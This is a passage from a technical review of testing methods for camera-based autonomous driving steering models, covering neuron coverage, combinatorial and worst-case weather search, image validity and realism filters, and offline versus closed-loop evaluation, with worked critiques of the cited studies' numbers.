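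*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes the difficulty of writing comprehensive, safety-relevant relations as a major limitation of metamorphic testing. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive relations from traffic rules automatically. Three testing experts rated how well each relation matched its traffic rule, and a separate study compared the violations with what people consider unsafe. Both checks are needed because a relation can match its traffic rule and still flag harmless driving.

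### Do violations predict crashes?

A more direct way to check a test oracle is to see whether violations occur before real or simulated crashes. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried this with recordings of 196 crashes in Udacity's driving simulator. They altered the images with Stable Diffusion XL, ran a copy of DAVE-2 on the original and altered images, and averaged the outputs over several frames to smooth out brief jumps.

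The study tested three relations. One changes the background slightly, one adds snow that partly hides the road, and one narrows the lane. All three require the steering to stay about the same, so the study does not address the objection that snow may change the correct response. The table compares these relations with DeepRoad and with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce familiar images and so can detect unfamiliar ones. Precision in the table is the share of warnings that preceded a crash.

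| Method | Crashes predicted, out of 196 | False alarms | Non-crash cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed background | 137 | 77 | 480 | 64% |
| Added snow | 141 | 72 | 480 | 66% |
| Narrowed lane | 135 | 87 | 480 | 61% |
| DeepRoad | 44 | 250 | 3,901 | 15% |
| Best autoencoder | 108 | 183 | 2,848 | 37% |

The snow relation predicted 72% of the crashes, compared with 22% for DeepRoad. The difference in precision is misleading, however, because the new relations were tested on far fewer non-crash cases, which left fewer chances for false alarms. The snow relation gave a false alarm in 15% of these cases, compared with 6% for DeepRoad. At a 15% rate, 3,901 non-crash cases would produce about 585 false alarms, and the snow relation's precision would fall from 66% to 19%.

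The same correction changes the comparison with the autoencoder. The study ranks methods by F1, a score that combines precision with the share of crashes predicted. The snow relation scores 0.69 and the autoencoder 0.44. With 2,848 non-crash cases for both, the snow relation would score about 0.37. It would still predict more crashes than the autoencoder, but with more than twice as many false alarms.

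The three relations also performed almost equally well. Changing the background predicted only four fewer crashes than adding snow, so the snow itself seems to have contributed little. The model's uncertainty was probably already high shortly before a crash, so almost any change to the image could shift its steering. Violations may therefore warn that the model is handling the original scene poorly, but they do not show that it would crash in snow, because the recorded crashes happened in the original weather.

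## Choosing which altered images to run

Combining even a few image transformations can create more tests than is practical to run. DeepTest uses seven simple transformations with ten settings each. If the tester can also leave any of them out, a single seed image has 11^7, or about 19.5 million, possible versions. For the 5,614 frames of the Udacity test drive, that makes 109 billion images, which would take about 24 years just to produce at 7 milliseconds each. So the tester needs a rule for choosing a tiny share of them.

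### Neuron coverage

Programmers judge how thoroughly they have tested ordinary software by code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. A bug cannot show up if no test runs the line that contains it. This measure is useless for a steering network, because every image passes through the same multiplications. For DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues therefore counted neurons instead of lines:

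neuron coverage = (neurons that at least one test activates) / (all neurons)

A neuron counts as activated if its output, scaled against the other outputs in its layer, exceeds a threshold. Tian and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2 for DeepTest. One common method scales the lowest output in the layer to 0 and the highest to 1. The table shows an invented layer of five neurons, with the scaled values in brackets.

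| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed image | 0 (0) | 1 (0.10) | 1 (0.10) | 6 (0.60) | 10 (1) |
| Foggy copy | 4 (0.50) | 0 (0) | 1 (0.13) | 5 (0.63) | 8 (1) |

The seed image activates D and E, so coverage is 40%. The foggy copy also activates A, which raises combined coverage to 60%. A third image that activated only A and E would not increase coverage, even if it made the model steer off the road.

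Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that unaltered images covered 78% of a DAVE-2 model's neurons at a threshold of 0, 13% at 0.2 and less than 1% at 0.75.

Coverage also depends on what counts as a neuron. A filter in a convolutional network produces a grid of values, one for each position in the image. Tian and colleagues average the grid and treat the filter as one neuron. A filter that responds strongly only to one small pedestrian has a low average, so it may count as inactive. Harel-Canada and colleagues seem to count every grid position as a separate neuron. They report 82,669 neurons for DAVE-2, which is exactly the number this method gives for an input of 100×100 pixels. Tian's method would give about 1,560. Coverage percentages from the two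 papers are therefore not comparable.

### DeepTest's greedy search

DeepTest uses neuron coverage to decide which combinations of transformations to keep. The search works as follows:

1. Take the top image from a stack, which at first holds the seed images.
2. Pick two transformations and a random setting for each, and apply both to the image.
3. Run the model on the result. If it activates a neuron that no earlier test has activated, keep it as a test and also put it on the stack. Put the two transformations in a queue, so that the program tries them again soon.
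4. If it activates no new neuron, discard it. After a set number of failures, go back to step 1.

This search is greedy, meaning it takes any immediate gain without planning ahead. It returns the images it keeps to the stack and can alter them again, so an image may accumulate many transformations. It also doesn't use the steering angle, so it discards even an image that causes a huge steering error if that image activates no new neuron.

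Tian and colleagues ran the search on 100 seed images. For comparison, they made 7,000 images by applying each of the 70 single settings to the same seeds.

| Network | Seeds only | 7,000 single alterations | Greedy search | Images from the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, convolutional part | 46% | 75% | 88% | 254 |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% | 221 |
| Rambo, network S1 | 44% | 57% | 64% | 864 for all of Rambo |
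| Rambo, network S2 | 30% | 58% | 70% | |
| Rambo, network S3 | 97% | 97% | 98% | |

The search covered more of Chauffeur with 254 images than the single alterations did with 7,000, though the 254 exclude images that the program made and discarded. The experiment also lacks a comparison with random pairs of transformations, so the gain may come from combining transformations rather than from the guidance. The seeds alone had covered 97% of S3, which contains 71% of Rambo's neurons, so the search had little left to cover there.

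### Does coverage track behaviour?

High coverage is useful only if it helps find faults. Tian and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether coverage changes with the steering angle. This correlation is 1 if two quantities always rise together, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and 0 if there is no such trend. The overall correlation was −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch. They conclude that coverage is a good approximation of how diverse the tests are.

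Only Epoch's correlation gives much support for this. The other two are statistically significant, but with thousands of images even a very weak trend would be. More importantly, the correlation is with the steering angle, not the steering error. Epoch activates more neurons when it steers one way than the other, which doesn't show whether it steers correctly.

DeepTest's own results allow a more direct check. For each transformation, the table shows how many extra neurons it activated in Epoch for a typical seed image and how many violations DeepTest reported.

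| Transformation | Extra neurons (median) | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Shear | 167 | 0 |
| Brightness | 113 | 32 |
| Rotation | 81 | 13 |
| Contrast | 75 | 12 |
| Translation | 65 | 35 |
| Scale | 39 | 10 |
| Blur | 9 | 27 |

Shear activated the most new neurons and produced no violations, while blur activated the fewest and produced 27. DeepTest's filter may explain why shear produced none, because it discards any setting that raises the average error too much. Even without shear, the number of new neurons activated had little relation to the number of violations.

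Chauffeur's recurrent part is another problem for the coverage measure. No single transformation raised that part's coverage by more than 0.4%, yet Chauffeur had ten times as many rain violations as Epoch.

### The case against neuron coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the assumption on a larger scale. They started with two standard adversarial attacks and added a term that penalizes a layer when a few neurons dominate it. By giving this term more or less weight, they could make sets of test images with higher or lower coverage. They produced 2,095 sets of 100 images for eight networks, then calculated how coverage correlated with three qualities of a good test set:

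| Quality | Strong positive correlations, out of 64 | Negative correlations, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the model | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread over the possible outputs | 3 | 21 |

They conclude that raising coverage makes it harder to produce a good test set, but stress that they found a lack of correlation and are not calling the measure useless.

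Two of the eight networks were driving models, both versions of DAVE-2 used with Udacity images. At DeepTest's threshold of 0.2, their correlations between coverage and successful attacks were −0.17, −0.16 and −0.10, so higher coverage didn't help but did little harm. These results are less informative than those for the other networks, because the added term raised the first model's coverage by an average of only 4% of its original value. The scoring was also crude, because the team divided the steering range into 2-degree steps and counted a defect when the output landed in a different step. A change of 0.1 degrees could therefore count while one of 1.9 degrees might not.

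The design also favours a negative result. The attack is optimised both to fool the model and to raise coverage, so giving more weight to coverage leaves less for fooling the model. The average success rate fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% at its highest weight. The images also contain computed noise instead of fog or rain. The study therefore shows that coverage is a poor goal for an adversarial attack, but it did not test DeepTest's search.

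In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) examined whether high-coverage images are better for retraining. They added 250 images at a time to the training data of eight image classifiers, always choosing those that raised coverage most. Coverage grew at every step, but robustness to attacks did not grow with it. All correlations between coverage measures and robustness measures were between −0.4 and 0.4.

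Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the work with nine models and added a better-controlled comparison. They retrained some models on images that had raised coverage and others on images that had not, and found no significant difference in model quality. If activating new neurons exposed new weaknesses, the first group should have done better.

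Neither study included a driving model. Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021), from Loyola University Maryland and the US standards institute NIST, studied how realistic transformations affect both the neuron coverage and the output of a trained driving network.

### Refined coverage criteria

Some researchers argue that the idea is sound but a single threshold is too crude. One refinement, k-multisection coverage, records the range of each neuron's output on the training data, divides it into k equal bands and counts how many bands the tests reach. Another, neuron boundary coverage, counts outputs that fall outside the training range. Yan's team included both and found that most of the criteria correlate with each other, so the refinements may add little. Such criteria also require access to the model's internals and training data. Neelofar and Aleti (2023) point out in *Towards Reliable AI*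 that testers may not have this access. A carmaker that buys its camera system from a supplier could easily lack it.

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a more radical change called NLC (short for neural coverage). It drops the threshold and measures how much the neurons' outputs vary across the tests, both individually and together. For a layer with m neurons, it adds up the absolute values of all the variances and covariances and divides by m². The network's total is the sum over its layers. Yuan's team reported that NLC outperformed earlier criteria.

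In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute that Yuan's variance-based score is a coverage measure. Suppose two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set includes the original tests. Yuan's team avoids this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the final score then depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first, and 100 if 10 and −10 do. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the score varied by up to 10.42%.

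Kim's team also found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the NLC score in every case, which undermines the claim that NLC describes the whole network. The score also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. The team accepts that NLC may still be useful for guiding a program that generates tests. All their experiments used image classifiers, so the numbers may not carry over to steering models, but the arithmetic of the example applies to any network.

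### Testing every pair of settings

Combinatorial testing selects tests that cover combinations of settings, without using the network's internals. It relies on the observation that most software failures depend on only a few factors. Four factors with three values each give 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests cover every pair of values from different factors.

Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues applied combinatorial testing to DeepTest's seven simple transformations in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021). They chose 19 seed images with different steering angles and ran Autumn, Chauffeur and Rambo on them. For each seed, they first tried all 70 single settings and kept those that changed every model's output by at most 0.1 on the Udacity scale. A program then generated a set of tests in which every pair of the remaining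 settings appeared at least once. Most seeds needed between 121 and 126 tests, compared with up to 19.5 million for all combinations.

For one seed, 95 of 121 tests changed Chauffeur's output by more than the allowed amount, and 29 changed Autumn's by more than that amount. Every setting in these tests had passed on its own, so only the combinations could have caused the violations. Transformations can exceed the limit together without any special interaction, since two changes of 0.08 in the same direction add up to 0.16. A single test can also contain all seven transformations, so the tester still has to find out which ones contributed to the violation.

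Chandrasekaran's team uses the preliminary check to remove invalid images, but the check removes the settings that make a model fail. If a slight increase in brightness makes Chauffeur steer off the road, the check classifies that brightness as invalid and no test includes it. A tester can avoid this by choosing the valid settings before running any model.

The experiment also shows that tests can greatly increase a driving model's neuron coverage without revealing a violation. For six seeds, the tests increased the coverage of Rambo's largest network more than tenfold. For four of those six, they activated thousands of new neurons, but none of the 490 tests changed Rambo's steering by more than 0.1.

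### Covering the operational design domain

Testers can apply the same method to driving conditions instead of software settings. The factors then come from the ODD, so the result describes the road and weather and does not depend on the model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention that Gladisch and colleagues had earlier combined time of day, sky, rain and road reflections in this way. The nine tests below cover every pair of values in an invented ODD.

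| Test | Light | Rain per hour | Visibility in fog | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | None | No fog | Motorway |
| 2 | Day | 10 mm | 200 m | Town |
| 3 | Day | 50 mm | 80 m | Rural |
| 4 | Dusk | None | 200 m | Rural |
| 5 | Dusk | 10 mm | 80 m | Motorway |
| 6 | Dusk | 50 mm | No fog | Town |
| 7 | Night | None | 80 m | Town |
| 8 | Night | 10 mm | No fog | Rural |
| 9 | Night | 50 mm | 200 m | Motorway |

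Night occurs with heavy rain in test 9 and with dense fog in test 7, but no test combines all three. If a model fails only under that combination, the tester will miss the failure. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 27 tests. Each test also needs many seed images, because one image of a rural road at dusk cannot represent all rural roads at dusk.

Quantities such as fog density vary continuously, so any choice of test values leaves gaps. *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2021), a system for writing driving simulations, combines combinatorial testing with low-dispersion sequences, which spread the test points so that no large region is left empty.

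### Searching for the worst weather

Coverage methods spread the tests out. A worst-case search concentrates them where the model does badly.

TACTIC, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021, searches for the kinds of weather in which a driving model makes the most errors. Its image translator, MUNIT, represents each image with a content code and a style code, and TACTIC searches the style codes. One style can be applied to many seed images, so the search finds conditions that cause errors on many roads, which is more useful to a developer than finding a single image that causes an error. But the developer still has to work out what kind of weather a style code represents.

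Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, build the search into the image generator. They train a CycleGAN to turn clear scenes into foggy ones and reward it for changing the steering angle:

L = (1 − α)·L_CycleGAN + α·(θ − |N(F(x)) − N(x)|)

Here x is the clear image, F(x) is its foggy version and N is the steering model. The weight α, which they set to 0.2, balances convincing fog against steering error. They describe θ as the minimum change in angle they want and set it to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees at the steering wheel.

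As printed, the formula does not do this. θ is a constant, so it doesn't affect the direction in which training adjusts the generator, and the reward keeps growing after the error passes 0.5 radians. Yet the paper reports that setting θ to 0 ruined the images and setting it to 1 slowed training. Either the program uses a different formula or these differences arose by chance.

The added reward had a large effect. AutoPilot, a relative of DAVE-2, predicted steering angles that differed by an average of 1.09 radians between fog made with the reward and fog made without it. Both versions show fog, so the difference comes from details the generator has learned to add that mislead this particular model, much as an adversarial attack does.

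Machiraju and Balasubramanian asked ten people to judge the images, and on average about 48% found the fog realistic enough compared with photographs of real fog. Raising α to 0.5 ruined the images. When they retrained AutoPilot on their synthetic fog, the average error on new images from the same generator fell from 1.81 to 0.17 radians. As with DeepTest's retraining, the gain may not carry over to real fog.

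### Why a search cannot give a failure rate

DeepTest's search produced 864 images for the Rambo model, and Tian's team reported 666 violations for it from guided search. If the violations come from those images, Rambo failed on 77% of them. The program chose the images for their effect on the network, so this figure does not show how often Rambo fails on altered images in general, let alone in bad weather. A search aimed directly at steering errors distorts the failure rate even more, and improving that search raises the rate even though the driving model has not changed.

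A failure rate on the road depends on how often each condition occurs:

failure rate = sum over all conditions of (share of driving in the condition × failure rate in the condition)

Suppose a model fails on 10% of frames in dense fog, and dense fog makes up 0.2% of its driving. Dense fog then adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The tester has to draw foggy scenes at random to measure the 10%, and needs weather records to obtain the 0.2%. Combinatorial tests supply neither number. Three of the nine tests in the ODD table have dense fog only because the fog setting has three values.

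A search is better suited to disproving a claim. If a developer says that the model never fails when visibility exceeds 80 m, one valid counterexample disproves it, and a search will probably find one sooner than random testing. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or the search may be poor. By contrast, if 3,000 independent random tests produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those test conditions is below about 0.1%. Consecutive frames from one drive are not independent, so 3,000 of them support a much weaker claim.

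## Checking that generated images are valid and realistic

A counterexample disproves a claim about a driving model only if the test image is valid. Testers can't inspect many thousands of images by eye, so they use automatic filters. Some filters measure how familiar an image is, while others check whether the road has stayed in place or whether the weather looks real.

### Distance from the training images

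DeepRoad's check for unfamiliar images, its input validator, measures how far a new image lies from the driving model's training images. Zhang and colleagues do not compare pixels directly. They run each image through the image classifier VGG and take two kinds of numbers from inside it. The content features are the outputs of one layer, which show what kind of pattern appears where. The style features come from a later layer. If that layer has N filters, each with outputs at M positions in the image, the outputs form a matrix F with N rows and M columns, and the style matrix is

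G = F·Fᵀ

Suppose one filter outputs 1, 0 and 2 at three positions, and another outputs 2, 0 and 1. Their entry in G is 1×2 + 0×0 + 2×1 = 4. Shuffling the positions in the same way for both filters doesn't change this sum, so G describes which patterns occur together but not where. That makes it a good description of textures such as snow.

For the 120×90-pixel images in the experiment, the two sets of features come to about 430,000 numbers per image. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a group of images varies most, reduces these to three numbers. The validator then averages the distances from the new image to the 100 nearest of 600 training images and rejects the new image if the average exceeds a threshold.

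At a threshold of 2.5, DeepRoad's input validation rejected 100% of rainy, 85% of snowy and 21% of sunny images. Zhang's team deliberately used only real photographs, so the experiment does not show whether DeepRoad's synthetic snow resembles real snow.

The validator detects images that differ from its training images, whether or not they are realistic. The training images show only sunny roads, so even a real photograph of snow should lie far from them. Zhang's team intended the validator for use in a moving car, where detecting unfamiliar conditions is useful. As a filter for generated tests, it would discard most of the snow and rain images that the tester set out to make, and would favour unrealistic snow images that still looked sunny.

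The validator has had only a limited test, even as a detector of bad weather. The sunny images came from the same project as the training images, while the rain and snow images came from YouTube videos shot with other cameras, so it may have partly detected differences between cameras rather than weather. It also calculates its three directions from a batch that includes 600 new images, which a car recording 20 frames per second would need 30 seconds to collect.

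### Human and automatic judgements of validity

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define an input as valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the task's labels. So an edited picture of a dog may look fake and still be a valid test for an animal classifier.

One study ran five test generators on three tasks: recognizing handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday photographs. The researchers recruited 220 people online to judge the images. Two people judged each image, and the researchers dropped any image whose validity the two disagreed about.

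They also tried two automatic validators, SelfOracle and DAIV. Both train an autoencoder on the classifier's training images and take it as a sign that an image is invalid if the autoencoder reproduces it poorly. SelfOracle, originally built for driving systems, sets its error threshold using only the training images. DAIV also needs images from outside the task.

The automatic validators accepted 84% of the images on average across the tasks. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of images that people judged valid, and the second is the share of those valid images that they judged to have kept the seed image's label.

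| Generator | What it changes | Digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Brightness and patches | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | Faint pixel noise | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | The code inside a generative model | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative model | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
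| DeepJanus | The outline of a digit | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not tested |

DeepXplore produced invalid images partly because its lighting change turned some of them almost completely white or black. People could read 90% of Sinvad's house numbers, but Sinvad had usually turned the original 5 into another digit, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer.

The study includes only images for which the classifier's output differed from the seed's label. This selection favours images whose correct label has changed, because even a perfect classifier's output would differ from the seed's label on them. The equivalent in a driving test is a convincing image of a snowy road that bends differently from the road in the seed image.

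The automatic validators agreed with people on 78% of images, on average, but were much worse at catching invalid ones. According to the published counts, people agreed that 95 images were invalid, of which SelfOracle rejected 29 and DAIV rejected 40. All 29 that SelfOracle rejected were house-number images from DeepJanus, and it rejected 75 of the 76 images in that set, valid or not.

SelfOracle also rejected 60 of DeepXplore's digits that people could read. The real digits have a perfectly black background, and DeepXplore's changes often made it slightly grey.

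On photographs, both validators scored 87% despite accepting every image, because people found only six images invalid. Riccio and Tonella explain that an autoencoder trained on very varied photographs learns so many small features that it can reproduce almost anything made from them, including a meaningless jumble. The same weakness may appear with street scenes, which are also rich in detail, but the study did not include driving images.

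### Comparing the road before and after

A more direct way to check label preservation is to compare each altered image with its seed image. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, introduced a score for this called one-class targeted semantic segmentation (OC-TSS). Baresi and colleagues use it to filter their diffusion images. A segmentation network marks the road pixels in both images, and the score measures how similar the two road areas are, from 0 to 1. The team discards any image that scores below 0.9.

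To choose this threshold, the team sorted 150 simulator images by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns. They compared the scores within and between these groups, looked at examples, and picked a cautious value.

Testers who reuse the 0.9 threshold also need to use the same formula for comparing the areas, because different formulas can give different scores for the same images. For example, if the road fills 20% of the picture and half of it disappears, 90% of all pixels still have the same label, but the area that is road in both images is only 50% of the area that is road in either.

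Baresi and colleagues checked the filter against human judgement with 108 pairs of images. For each of their three editing strategies, they chose 18 pairs that had passed and 18 that had failed. Participants judged whether both images showed the same road shape and direction of turn. At least two-thirds of them agreed on 87 pairs:

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
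| Filter passed the image | 48 | 3 |
| Filter rejected the image | 16 | 20 |

The team reports that the filter wrongly passed 3% of the images, or 3 of all 87 pairs. But a tester uses only the images that pass, and 3 of the 51 that passed should have been rejected, or about 6%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 16%.

Of the 36 rejected images, 16 (44%) were fine. People failed to agree on 18 of the 54 rejected pairs and 3 of the 54 that passed, so many of the rejected images were probably borderline.

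In normal use, the filter rejected about 48% of images from instruction editing, 12% from inpainting with refinement and under 1% from inpainting. Inpainting's rate is so low because it copies the road pixels from the seed image, so the rate doesn't show whether the rest of the image is valid. If 44% of the rejected instruction-editing images were in fact good, the filter wrongly rejects about 21% of all the images that method makes.

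These wrong rejections waste time and may also bias the tests. Dense fog hides the distant road, so the segmentation network may detect less road, which lowers the score even though the road has not moved. The filter could then remove the images with the most severe weather and keep only the mild ones.

It can also miss changes within the road. If a lane marking moves sideways, the road area stays the same, but the correct steering angle may change. For city driving, Baresi's team applied the same 0.9 threshold separately to pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights, so that a large road area could not hide a missing pedestrian.

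### Human and machine ratings of realism

An image can pass the road check and still look fake. In a second study by Baresi and colleagues, participants rated the realism of 90 single images from 1 to 5. The set contained 18 images from each strategy, all of which had passed the filter, plus 18 simulator images and 18 real photographs.

Instruction editing was the least realistic of the three strategies. Its difference in realism was medium when compared with both inpainting (0.5) and inpainting with refinement (0.6). Inpainting with refinement was only slightly more realistic than plain inpainting (0.17). Instruction editing also caused the most driving failures, and Baresi's team names its lower realism as a likely reason. Some of those failures may therefore have been caused by strange-looking images that no real camera would record.

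Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, replaced the human raters with three AI models that can interpret images. They added fog, rain, snow or night to 40 clear-weather driving photographs, using two image-editing libraries and four generative models. Each AI rater saw the original and the altered image, and accepted the altered one only if the new condition looked convincing and the rest of the scene was unchanged.

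The best generator, Alibaba's Qwen Image Edit Plus, had an acceptance rate of 94.8%, compared with 26.3% for the better of the two libraries. The libraries did best on fog, at just over 60%. They use simple operations such as adding noise and lowering contrast, so their low rates are not evidence against physics-based fog or rain.

The two kinds of tool also fail in different ways. For the better library, 97.5% of rejections were only for poor realism. For the generators, 66.7% of Qwen's rejected images and 74.0% of OpenAI's were rejected only for changes to the scene. Testers should therefore mainly check realism when they use simple filters, and mainly check that the road and traffic are unchanged when they use a good generator.

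The jury also judged real photographs, for weather alone, and accepted 93.3% of those taken in rain and 91.7% of those taken in snow. Ruck and colleagues suggest that light rain or patchy snow may be too subtle for the judges to detect. If so, such a filter would favour dramatic weather over ordinary conditions.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 43.8% of the altered images, while the other two judges accepted 72.2% and 75.9%. Yet Gemini accepted 99.4% of the real photographs, more than either of the others. It may have been the best at telling altered images from real ones, in which case averaging the three judges' results overstates how realistic the altered images are. Ruck's team did not compare the judges with human raters.

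They also measured realism by distance, much as DeepRoad's validator measures familiarity, but they compared synthetic images with real photographs of the target weather. For a synthetic snow image, they calculated its distance to real snow photographs, then subtracted its distance to bad-weather photographs in general. Realistic snow images therefore score well, which avoids the main problem with using DeepRoad's validator as a filter.

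The distance measure is still unreliable for night scenes. It placed every method's night images 65 to 110 times as far from the reference as real ones, although the jury accepted 95.8% of the night images from the two best generators. Ruck's team suspects that overall colour and brightness dominate the measure.

### Image-quality scores and driving errors

Researchers often judge image generators by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A network turns each image into a list of features. If the features have means μ1 and μ2 and covariance matrices C1 and C2 in the two sets, then

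FID = |μ1 − μ2|² + trace(C1 + C2 − 2·(C1·C2)^½)

An FID score of 0 means that the two sets of images have the same feature means and covariances. Because FID compares whole sets, it cannot identify a single bad image. It also does not check whether each generated image matches its seed image, so a generator that mirrored every road could still get a good score.

Lambertenghi and Stocco tested whether FID and 12 other existing scores predict how driving models behave. They used two kinds of GAN, each at three stages of training, to make simulated images look real. They compared the models' errors on these generated images with their errors on matching real photographs. They tested a vehicle detector on 1,064 pairs of street scenes and a version of DAVE-2 on 197 pairs from a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track.

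The table shows how strongly some of the scores correlated with the models' prediction errors. Where it gives a range, the values come from the six trained GANs.

| Score | What it compares | Vehicle detection | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Sets of images | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| KID, a relative of FID | Sets of images | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and structure of two images | −0.03 to 0.26 | −0.39 to −0.03 |
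| OC-TSS | Vehicle or road areas of two images | 0.15 to 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.44 |

Neither of FID's correlations with prediction error was statistically significant. SSIM rises as two images become more alike, so its correlation with error should be negative. For vehicle detection it was mostly positive, so images closer to the real photograph tended to produce larger errors.

OC-TSS, which here measures difference instead of similarity, was the only score with a stable relation to prediction error in both tasks. But its highest correlation, 0.57, accounts for only about a third of the variation in error. A tester can use such a score to help choose between generators, but not to establish that a particular violation is genuine.

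The study did not include synthetic weather, for which SSIM would be an even worse guide. Fog is supposed to change brightness and contrast, so comparing a foggy image with its seed would penalize the intended effect.

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) measures fidelity for a particular driving model. It runs matching real and synthetic images through three fixed models, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. The result is closer to what a tester needs to know, but the method requires a matching real photograph of the same view, which synthetic snow images lack.

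### Limits set by human vision

Realistic weather can also be so severe that nobody could drive in it. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that an image change which does not affect people's decisions should not affect the model's either. They measure the size of a change as

Δv = 1 − VIF

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, is an existing score that equals 1 when an altered image is as good as the original. They set Δv to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture.

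To find the human limits, the researchers showed photographs to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car in the picture. Accuracy fell significantly at a Δv of 0.77 for contrast, 0.84 for frost, 0.87 for brightness and 0.98 for an out-of-focus lens.

Up to that limit, a model should be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. None of the 13 image classifiers in the study met this requirement with 95% confidence, though some came close. With added noise, for example, ResNet50's accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 99.1%.

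These limits do not carry over directly to steering tests. Hu and colleagues did not test fog or rain, and spotting a car is a different task from judging a bend. The limits also depend on the images used, and the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84 with a collection of much smaller images. To set limits for steering, a tester would have to repeat the experiment with road scenes and ask people which way the road goes. VIF is also better suited to changes such as blur and noise than to a GAN's repainting of a whole scene.

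### A worked order of checks

Suppose a tester wants snowy versions of sunny recordings to test a steering model. The tester completes steps 1 to 5 before running the model, so that the model's output cannot influence which images the tester keeps.

1. Confirm that the operational design domain includes snow, and write down what must stay the same, such as the shape of the road, the lane positions and the other vehicles.
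2. Compare each snowy image with its seed, using separate scores for the road, lane markings and vehicles. Allow for things that real snow would hide.
3. Check whether people can still tell where the road goes. Put the images in which they cannot into a separate test that expects the car to slow down or stop.
4. Compare the remaining images with real snow photographs, not with the sunny training images. Run some other real snow photographs through the same filter, and loosen it if it rejects many of them.
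5. Show people a random sample of accepted and rejected images without revealing which is which, and estimate both error rates.
6. Run the steering model and have people inspect the violations.

The last step is necessary because invalid images are likely to be much more common among the violations than among the tests. Suppose the tester makes 1,000 images by instruction editing and 520 pass the road check. If 6% of those are invalid, 31 images are invalid and 489 are valid. If the model then fails on 5% of the valid images and 80% of the invalid ones, the tester gets about 24 genuine violations and 25 false alarms.

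## Testing the whole car in simulation instead of single images

Even a genuine violation on a valid image does not show that the car would leave its lane. A steering model outputs a new angle many times a second, so it can correct one bad angle almost at once. But a persistent error can push the car off the road even if it is too small for an offline test to report.

### Drift from the lane centre

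Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m drives along a straight road at 50 km/h, and on one frame the model steers 5 degrees too far to the right. At 20 frames per second, the car moves less than 1 cm sideways before the next frame, though it now points about 1.2 degrees to the right. If the model then steers back, the error does no harm.

If the model steers 0.2 degrees too far to the right on every frame, every frame would still pass, because the error is less than half of DeepTest's tolerance even on the strictest reading. By the drift formula given earlier, the car would be 0.12 m off centre after one second, 0.48 m after two and 1.1 m after three. By then, a car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane would have crossed the marking.

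This calculation assumes that the model never corrects for the drift. If a model with the same bias also steered back by 1 degree for every metre off centre, it could settle 0.2 m from the centre, where the two effects cancel. An offline test may give both models the same score.

### Offline and closed-loop results compared

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) measured how often the two kinds of test disagree. The team tested two models, Autumn and Chauffeur, on 50 random scenarios with different roads, traffic and weather, generated in the commercial driving simulator PreScan. In the offline test, the simulator's autopilot supplied the correct steering angles, and a model failed if its average error was 2.5 degrees or more. In the closed-loop test, the model steered, and it failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from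 the lane centre. A follow-up by Ul Haq and colleagues used 90 scenarios and added the contest winner, Komanda.

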